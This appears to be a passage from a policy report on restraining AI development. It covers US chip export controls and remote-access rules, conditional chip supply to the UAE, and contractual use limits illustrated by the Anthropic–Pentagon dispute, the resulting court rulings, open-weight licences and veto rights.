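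## Withholding chips and computing power

A developer can hardly train a frontier model without chips that only a few factories can make, and these are harder to replace than an investor. Since 2022, the United States has used this dependence to hold back AI development in China, mainly through export controls. These are government rules that require a licence before goods, software or technology reach foreign persons or places.

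### The supply chain and the licence

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used for frontier training, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Factories print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Japanese and American firms supply most of the other equipment.

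A restrainer can withhold any of these products, but how soon this affects the target depends on the product. A developer that cannot buy chips may have to shrink or postpone its next training run. Withholding lithography machines does not affect that run, but it limits the chips that the target's own country can make several years later. Barnett thinks a new way of making chips is unlikely to soon remove the need for these huge factories, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

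American controls also cover goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government can require a licence for a product that a foreign company makes with American technology, software or equipment. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some of these, so TSMC cannot simply supply a buyer that Nvidia has to refuse.

Before a sale, the exporter calculates the chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. If the chip exceeds the legal threshold, the exporter checks the destination, the intended use, and where the buyer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, any of which can trigger the licence requirement. The exporter then applies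 to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve on conditions such as a ban on resale or military use. If the buyer breaks those conditions, BIS can fine the company or put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

### How Washington brought in the Netherlands and Japan

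The United States could not by itself cut off China's supply of chipmaking equipment. If it had stopped only its own companies from selling to China, the Dutch company ASML and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron could have taken some of the orders, and American manufacturers would have lost business for little gain in security.

American officials began with the most advanced machines. After they lobbied the Dutch government in 2018 and 2019, it withheld the licence that ASML needed to ship EUV equipment to China. ASML could still sell deep ultraviolet machines, an older type that can produce fairly advanced chips if the factory exposes each layer several times. In October 2022 Washington restricted exports of American equipment and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese factories, before reaching an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023. The three governments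 did not publish its terms. Japan introduced controls on 23 types of equipment that July, and Dutch controls on the better deep ultraviolet machines took effect in September.

Washington could appeal to Japan and the Netherlands as allies that depend on it for defence and share some of its concerns about China. It could also use American law to put pressure on them. ASML's machines contain American parts, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) used those parts as grounds to claim control over some older models that the Dutch rules had left out. The Dutch government brought these models under its own licensing in 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes how Washington added two foreign direct product rules and new controls on high-bandwidth memory that December.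 The equipment rule exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. Allies could therefore make licensing decisions for their own companies as long as those decisions largely matched what Washington wanted.

Neither ally fully explained its decision, so it is hard to separate the effect of the threat from that of shared concern. The slow negotiations gave Chinese factories time to buy heavily before the restrictions took effect. China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in early 2024, though many of those machines were older types that remained legal.

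### From the first ban to licensed sales

The chip rules of October 2022 covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia designed versions with slower links that it could legally sell to China. A year later BIS closed this gap. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*, BIS also extended the controls to countries in the Middle East and to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. Nvidia responded with a much weaker chip, the H20.

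In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration also banned Nvidia's H20 chip that spring, then reversed the ban. In November it blocked the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the B30A would have been more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip.

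A month later President Trump agreed to sell China the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell but almost six times as powerful as the H20. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) attributes the decision to a compromise by officials who would not send Blackwell chips but believed that sending no chips would help Huawei sell its own. The chips pass through the United States for a security review, and the government collects a 25 per cent import tax on them.

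In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain advanced chips to China and Macau. A supplier may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers for use in the United States. It must also show that the sales will not divert factory capacity from American customers, and the buyer must screen remote users. Reuters reports that the government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

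### The rules in December 2026

While direct sales were restricted, Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. In October 2023 BIS required a licence for chips sent abroad "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not make clear that this covered computing time. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Because the Diffusion Rule was not enforced, this route stayed open for another eighteen months.

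The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally ended the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on the export of model weights.

| Transaction | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Chips for China, or for a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere | A licence. BIS considers the H200 and similar chips case by case and continues to block more advanced ones |
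| Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports monthly |
| Chips for the United Arab Emirates | A licence, except for approved recipients |
| Chips for a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo | A licence, unless those companies use the computing power only for commercial recommendation systems |
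| Location checks on chips | No general legal duty. Nvidia has announced its own requirement for some customers |

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 chips. At an assumed but realistic sustained rate of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, they would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years for 10^26. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for research and modest services, but not for a frontier training run. Splitting the work between sites that operate as one system does not avoid the limit, because BIS adds up the capacity of such "linked data centers", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

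The duty also applies after the chips are delivered. If an operator later starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. An exporter must ask who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the operator cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. Existing operators have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or stop the service.

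BIS's authority for all this is uncertain. The Export Control Reform Act covers goods, software and technology, and BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it power over remote access. BIS maintains that the 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable.

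Enforcement depends on a very small staff. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that eight export-control officers worked abroad in 2025, only one of them in Southeast Asia. The number should reach 20 by the end of 2026, and could reach 65 a year later if Congress approves the money. Even an officer's visit may not reveal that servers have been diverted. According to one indictment, a company sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China, then deceived an officer who came to check its servers.

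Chips that report their location would reduce the need for visits. Nvidia built software for this but opposed a legal requirement to use it. According to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026), Nvidia partly changed course on 30 November 2026 by announcing that specialised cloud companies outside the United States must use its tool, which already monitors more than 100,000 processors. The proposed Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory. Barnett recommends a stricter version in which a chip works only if it proves where it is, because an owner who can switch off the check can hide the chip.

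He also recommends that governments steer small buyers towards renting, which keeps hardware in large data centres that officials can find. A cloud company can cut off a Chinese customer within hours, but Nvidia cannot recall an H200 from China. American rules only partly steer buyers towards renting. Washington has licensed H200 sales, while operators of Southeast Asian data centres with Chinese clients expect licences for large rentals to be hard to win. If they are right, part of the reason is that rented chips may be from a newer, more powerful generation. Even so, a restrainer that wants to keep its leverage should generally prefer renting chips out to selling them.

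### Conditional supply to the Emirates

Under conditional supply, the restrainer provides chips as long as the recipient meets certain conditions. The United Arab Emirates is the main example. Its national AI company, G42, had close ties to Chinese technology firms until American officials made clear that it had to choose between Chinese and American technology. G42 removed Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024.

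In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. The United States approved chip supplies, while the Emirates committed to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure and prevent the chips from being diverted, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. A July 2026 rule moved the Emirates into a group of close export-control partners and let its government agencies, G42, G42's cloud subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips there without a licence. Everyone else in the country still needs a licence.

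For G42 and Core42, this access expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS renews it. Nobody outside the government seems to know what becoming an American company would require. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) suggests that it could mean incorporating in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American owner, or setting up a separate American-controlled board for sensitive work. Export-control specialists told the publication that they had never seen such a clause and did not know whether to take it seriously.

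The Emirates have no good alternative to American chips. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much* (2026) reports that no competitor matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that AMD and Qualcomm chips need the same American approval. But the United States would also lose by withholding chips. The Emirates have pledged $1.4 trillion of investment, and American military bases there have become more important during the war with Iran. One analyst quoted by EnterpriseAM expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring G42. That seems more likely than a restructuring, because the American demand is vague and both sides can easily treat it as satisfied.

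The Emirati terms show that a supplier can change a company's ownership, investments and choice of partners. Denial gives the supplier no such influence, because the target has no supply left to lose. A serious weakness of conditional supply is that every delivery makes the target more capable, and the target keeps the chips if it later breaks the terms.

### What the controls have done to Chinese computing power

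The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips provide about 22 per cent of China's AI computing power in 2026, and that remote access to chips abroad provides another 24 per cent. According to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), the institute expects China's total to reach the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips by the end of the year. Smuggled chips would account for roughly 370,000 of these and rented chips for roughly 410,000. The news reports do not explain how the institute reached its figures, so the figures are rough guides. The institute has also argued for stricter controls.

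Court cases cannot confirm an estimate of this size. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that would be about 60,000 chips, roughly a sixth of the institute's figure. The rest may have escaped detection, or the estimate may be too high. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of smuggling, but in December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed it happens.

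Licensed sales may matter more than either. The nearly 900,000 approved chips include models weaker than the H200, and they may not all have been delivered. If all of them had been H200s and had reached their buyers, they would make up more than half of China's expected total.

The November rule should have a larger effect in 2027. The institute had expected China to add 1.3 million H100 equivalents that year, about half of them through remote access. If the rule stopped all new rentals, China would finish 2027 with about 2.35 million instead of 3 million. If it ended existing rentals too, the total would be about 1.94 million, roughly a third below the forecast. These estimates are upper limits on the rule's effect, because BIS may grant some licences and some operators may smuggle their chips into China after losing their Chinese customers. There are early signs of compliance, though. Mint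 reports that the Malaysian arm of Damac, a data-centre company that serves Alibaba, gave up a $49 million land purchase the day after the rule took effect.

The effect on models is harder to see. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. It compared when each country's models first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in its December 2025 trends report that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In late 2026, researchers in both countries still estimated an American lead of about six months.

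None of these figures measures what the controls achieved, since nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would be with unlimited chips. These developers also learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, which chip controls do not affect. Comparing the best models misses a large part of the controls' effect, because a company with few chips may train one excellent model and then have too little computing power to serve many customers or run many experiments.

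### Does denial speed up domestic substitutes?

Huang and other critics argue that export controls give the Chinese market to Huawei, which then earns the money and experience to build better chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but some evidence supports it. Chinese companies intensified their work on AI chips after the first controls in 2022, and officials pressed them to buy domestic products. After the rule of November 2026, Huawei said its next AI chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned.

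American restrictions do not appear to be the main cause of China's push for self-sufficiency in chips. China had made this a national goal well before 2022, and when Washington offered the H200, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying it. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) cites reports that Chinese officials would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. They also considered making imports depend on purchases of Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. China has been cut off once already, so it has good reason to expect it again.

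Withholding chips has probably sped up China's effort to make its own, but resuming sales would not end it. The restrainer therefore has to estimate how soon Chinese substitutes will be good and plentiful enough. They are scarce for now, partly because of Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories need more steps to print fine circuits and discard more faulty chips. Over a decade, this makes the equipment controls more important than the chip controls, though they get less attention. If China develops its own EUV machines, American chip controls will lose most of their effect within a few years.

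### Slower training is not safer training

American officials have justified the controls by citing China's military use of AI and the need to keep the American lead. By making Chinese training runs smaller, the controls may also delay dangerous abilities, which gives everyone more time. But they do not require developers to test their models, protect the weights or stop when they find a dangerous behaviour. A company that has fallen behind may cut its testing to catch up, or use its few chips to improve performance and leave none for safety research.

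Withholding chips could improve safety indirectly if the leading developers use some of their longer lead to take precautions, as in Carlsmith's idea of "burning" a lead. If they instead use it to release more powerful models sooner, the longer lead does nothing for safety, and the restrained country will conclude that the purpose was competition.

The controls also fit badly with the condition for compliance, G − pC < S. China cannot end them by making its training safer, so they add nothing to S, the value of stopping. Washington relaxed them for the H200 as part of a wider bargain over trade and technology, and its conditions concerned money, American supply and limits on military use. It could instead attach safety terms to a licence. For instance, before providing chips for a large training run, a cloud company might have to confirm that an independent assessor had examined the run.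 Neither the H200 conditions in the Federal Register nor the reported terms for the Emirates include such a requirement.

### How a compute limit loses its force

If a limit is set at C₀ and better algorithms improve efficiency by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for the same ability after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

Suppose training a model to have a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and states prohibit training runs of that size. If the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, the lowest estimate Barnett cites, the same ability will take 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, after two years. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, the highest estimate, the ability will take 10^26 / 3,600, or about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

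At the rate assumed earlier, a developer needs about 29,000 H100s to perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. To reach the same ability two years later, it would need about 3,200 at the low estimate, still enough to fill a conspicuous data centre, or eight at the high estimate, which fit in one server. The American threshold for cloud access weakens in the same way. In 100 days, 750 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company could stay below the threshold and reach the ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today in about three years and four months at the low estimate, or about eleven months at the high estimate.

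Better algorithms are less of a concern if the restraining party only wants to stay ahead, because its own developers also benefit from them and have more chips to run them on. They are a much greater problem if it wants to prevent a particular ability, since a bioweapons assistant is just as dangerous when better models exist elsewhere.

Barnett describes several other ways in which governments could lose this means of restraint, some involving the hardware itself. Governments that expect a future ban may stockpile chips, or refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres. Smuggled chips leave no reliable records, and the number of chips hidden from officials could grow large enough for a major training run even if most of the world's chips remain easy to find. Even when officials find the chips, an operator may deceive the monitoring equipment.

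Developers could also evade the limits by learning to train one dangerous model across many small clusters, each below the legal size. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or lower the permitted size, but each step would affect more harmless users. They could also restrict research on distributed training and better algorithms. Relatively few people can do frontier research at present, so a secret state programme might have trouble recruiting them unnoticed, though this obstacle would disappear if AI systems could do the research.

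Political support can also fail. As dependence on AI grows, a halt becomes more disruptive, and AI companies will have more money and influence to oppose restrictions. If AI projects spread more widely, the consent of more governments would matter, and a war between the United States and China could end cooperation altogether. Barnett rates company influence and weak enforcement as reversible, but considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to undo.

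## Use limits and cut-off rights in contracts

Export controls mainly restrict who may have a chip. Without any new law, a supplier can also use a contract to limit what the customer does with a product, and can refuse to deal with anyone who rejects its terms. This works as long as the customer wants the product more than it dislikes the terms.

### How a contract restrains

Suppose a cloud company rents chips to an AI developer and wants to limit what the developer trains. Its contract would need five provisions.

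The *permitted-use clause* sets the limit, such as a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP without an outside safety assessment. A numerical limit is easier to apply than a ban on "dangerous" training, which each side will interpret in its own favour. A *reporting or audit duty* lets the cloud company check whether the developer is keeping to the limit. The developer might have to announce large runs in advance or open its logs to an auditor. The *trigger* is the event that allows the company to act, such as a missed report, a failed test or a change of owner.

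The supplier then needs a *right to suspend or terminate* the service. Many contracts first give the customer time to correct a breach, so a developer with 30 days to do so can finish a forbidden 25-day run before the supplier may cut it off. The last provision is a *remedy in court*. Damages normally cover only the supplier's own financial loss, which may be close to nothing if the developer has paid its bills. A supplier that wants the training to stop needs an injunction, a court order to stop it.

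In the compliance condition G − pC < S, the audit duty raises p, the chance that a breach is detected and acted on. The cut-off and the court remedy make up C, the customer's loss.

Several kinds of company can hold such terms, and they reach different stages of a project.

| Who holds the terms | Typical terms | Stage reached | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Limits on resale and end use | Chips | Cannot take back delivered chips |
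| Cloud provider | Rules on workloads, right to suspend | Cluster, training, and running the model | Often cannot see what the customer computes |
| Investor | Conditions on each payment, access to information | Any stage that needs new money | Other investors may ask for less |
| Model supplier | Prohibited uses, right to close accounts | Limited and general release | Loses control of copies that customers hold |
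| Customer | Required tests, notice of changes, right to cancel | Release | Covers only the product it buys |

Only cloud providers and investors have much influence over training. A company that is both, as Microsoft has been for OpenAI, may negotiate rights that go well beyond ordinary terms of service.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

The best-documented dispute over a use limit is between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations,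 but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had little beyond a permitted-use clause to restrain the Department, and the court calls its usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts. Monitoring software on Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, scored each prompt for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything. Once a model was running on Department systems, Anthropic could not change it or shut it down.

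In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment, and the Department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Department contract for AI services, which meant that an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general rule.

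Anthropic's chief executive gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), two days after a meeting with Hegseth. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was narrower. He accepted that they might one day be vital to national defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to run them. He had offered to work with the Department on reliability, but it had not accepted.

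The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons and only wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The German broadcaster DW quotes him as adding that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal.

If both sides meant what they said, they were arguing over who would interpret the limit. Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute might depend on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". Buying location records in bulk may be lawful, but Anthropic would still call it mass surveillance once an AI system had combined the records. The Department offered new wording shortly before its deadline, but Anthropic said the attached legal language would let officials ignore the safeguards whenever they chose.

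### Loss of the contract and the supply-chain designation

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the Department's partners and from other agencies. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

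At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began to remove Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

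The Department's actions did not fit its claim that Anthropic was dangerous. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on contract wording. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

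### OpenAI's replacement deal

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the break. By OpenAI's account, the agreement allows use for "all lawful purposes" but prohibits using the model to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Department policy requires human control. A few days later, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules in force at signing, so later changes to those rules would not loosen it.

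OpenAI accepted a weaker use clause than Anthropic wanted. The clause ties its limits to existing law and policy, so it prohibits little that those rules do not already prohibit. But OpenAI kept more practical control, saying that it would run the model in the cloud and operate its own safety software. That gives it a better chance of noticing a breach and a way to stop the service. In an internal memo that later reached the press, and that the district court quotes, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He runs Anthropic, which had just lost the business to OpenAI, and outsiders cannot test his claim without seeing how the software works on classified systems.

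### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department had relied on two statutes. In the California case, District Judge Lin (2026) suspended the measures on 26 March. Her order did not require the Department to buy Claude or prevent it from changing supplier. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond before punishing it. The statute in that case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found that this did not describe Anthropic.

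The second statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which lets the Department exclude a product if "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Department's decision by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic fitted the statute's definition.

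The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports the majority's holding that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating the product, whatever Anthropic's motive. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered versions. The court also cited past refusals, although Anthropic had later resolved them.

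This reading is so broad that it could cover any major developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests, although the Secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The reading also creates a problem for anyone designing a restraint. Anthropic's contractual limit was lawful but could not be enforced technically. A refusal trained into the model works without the customer's cooperation, but the court treated that as a reason to exclude the supplier.

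The D.C. ruling lets the Department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. It does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit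 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The Department's exclusion of Claude stands unless the full court reverses the ruling.

### Who should decide military use

The government argues that the elected president commands the armed forces, and that Congress and the courts decide what is lawful. In its view, an unelected supplier such as Anthropic takes over part of that decision when it adds its own prohibitions. The Department also feared delay in an emergency. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led its negotiations, said that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He described this as an approval role in military operations. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

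Anthropic agreed that the Department makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It claimed only the right to decide what it sells. It knows how its models fail, it stated its limits before the new contract, and it offered to help the Department switch to another supplier.

The government is right that a commander should not need a company's permission in the middle of an operation, but that doesn't mean the company must sell for every lawful purpose. If the Department can buy a comparable model elsewhere, the government still decides military policy when Anthropic refuses. The argument for overriding the company would be stronger if only one model were good enough, or if all suppliers insisted on the same terms, because suppliers could then decide military policy by refusing. Hegseth's remark about many other vendors therefore weakens his complaint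 about a veto.

Amodei's objection on surveillance is to what the law allows. Congress could address it for every supplier by restricting the purchase of personal data, whereas a contract protects the public only until the agency finds a supplier with looser terms.

### A customer that can leave and retaliate

In this dispute Anthropic was trying to restrain the Department. Its only threat was to withhold Claude, and the Department had substitutes. These were probably imperfect, given the six-month transition and the later interest in Mythos, but they were good enough for the Department to accept losing Claude, as France accepted losing American help when it built a bomb.

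The Department could also make it expensive for Anthropic to keep the limit. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, because defence contractors would also have to drop Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the designation, and one partner moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competing model.

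Suppose such retaliation would cost another supplier $2 billion, and that supplier puts the chance of it at one in ten. The expected loss is $200 million, twice the yearly value of the contract, so the supplier might drop its limits without being threatened. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

Anthropic kept its limits but lost the Department as a customer. The Department still has no right to use Claude for the two purposes, but it can ask other AI companies to allow them. Anthropic's refusal may have helped produce the extra wording in OpenAI's agreement, which came after the public argument. However, neither OpenAI nor the Department has shown what it would have signed otherwise.

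### Cutting off customers because of their owners

A supplier can also base access on who owns the customer. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using Claude if they are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another country it does not serve. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so it also covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group.

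Ownership is easier to check than how a customer uses a model, because company registers and accounts often show it and the supplier does not have to read anyone's prompts. The rule still misses a company in which a Chinese investor holds 49 per cent, and a barred company can try to buy access through a reseller. Amodei says that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. The cut-off supported American government policy, so Anthropic did not risk punishment at home. The customers it cut off could switch to Chinese models, many of them free to download, so the rule probably inconveniences Chinese AI projects more than it stops them.

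OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several developers, also follows from a change of ownership. SpaceX, which makes the competing Grok models, bought Cursor, and on 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. It proposed 12 November as the date, which gave Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare.

OpenAI can enforce such a decision by refusing Cursor's requests, while Anthropic had no similar way to cut off the copies of Claude on Pentagon systems. But Cursor's users can choose other models, and SpaceX could still train its own. The plan would do very little to make the buyer's AI work safer, and OpenAI would lose a customer to its competitors.

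### Licence terms on open weights

The developer of an open-weight model can limit how others use it through a licence published with the files. Meta's licences for its Llama models, for example, prohibit military use and several kinds of harmful use. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on an early Llama model. Meta said this broke its terms, but it had no account to close and could not recall the files.

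All but the first of the five provisions are weak or missing here. Users run the model on their own computers and report nothing, so the developer usually learns of a breach only if the user publishes it. Terminating the licence changes the user's legal position, but the model keeps working. Someone who received the weights from a friend may never have accepted the licence. The developer could then try to sue for copyright infringement, but the law is unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights, since a computer produces them during training. Even if the developer won, a foreign military laboratory could ignore an American judgment.

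A licence does influence companies that have assets in the developer's country and lawyers who read the terms. These companies may avoid a prohibited use because it could harm their reputation or a later sale of the business. But they are seldom the users a restrainer worries about most. Many open-weight models also have permissive licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, that don't limit how the model is used.

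### What better drafting cannot fix

A contract generally gives rights only to the parties who sign it. If a customer breaches the contract by using a model for an attack, the victims usually cannot sue under it, and the supplier may prefer to settle quietly. The contract could give outsiders a right to enforce its terms, but suppliers have little reason to invite lawsuits. The supplier and customer can also agree to relax a safety term whenever it suits them both. Victims may have claims under other laws, but usually only after the harm has occurred. A government can act earlier and without a contract, as one did when it ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

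Court cases are slow compared with AI projects. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Department's decision while the case continued, but agreed to hear it quickly. The ruling still came 200 days after Anthropic's petition, and a training run of a few months could finish in that time. The Department had given its offices 180 days from early March to remove Claude, so that period ended about three weeks before the ruling. A restrainer that relies on contract terms should therefore secure the right to suspend first and argue afterwards. To use that right in practice, it must run the chips or the model itself.

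Suppliers are also reluctant to use the rights they have. A supplier that cuts off a large customer loses revenue immediately, while much of the benefit goes to the public. A cloud company that depends on one developer for a tenth of its income will look for reasons to accept that developer's explanation of a suspicious training run. Independent auditors could make such a run harder to excuse, as long as the contract requires the supplier to act on their findings.

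Most of these contracts restrict what people do with a finished model. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was entirely about use, and no result in court would have changed what Anthropic or OpenAI trained next. One common term that restricts training forbids a supplier's customers to use a model's answers to train a competing model. It is difficult to enforce because a customer can collect the answers through many ordinary-looking accounts. It also protects the supplier's business, whether or not the competing model would be dangerous. To restrain a training run by contract, the restrainer would need to agree terms before the run starts with the company that provides the computing power or the money.

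## Veto rights and joint approval of releases

A veto right is a recognised power to block a decision that another party would otherwise take alone. Most contract terms let a supplier act after the customer has broken them, but a veto works earlier, because the other party needs the holder's agreement before it goes ahead. In AI, business partners and boards have held veto rights mainly over releases, when the developer already has a finished model and is in a hurry to sell it.

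### The parts of a veto

A veto covers only the decision it names. A right to block "public release" does not cover internal use, and the two sides may disagree about whether a small test on real users counts as a release. The holder's incentives also matter, because a partner that will earn money from the model has little reason to block it, while a competitor may block too many releases.

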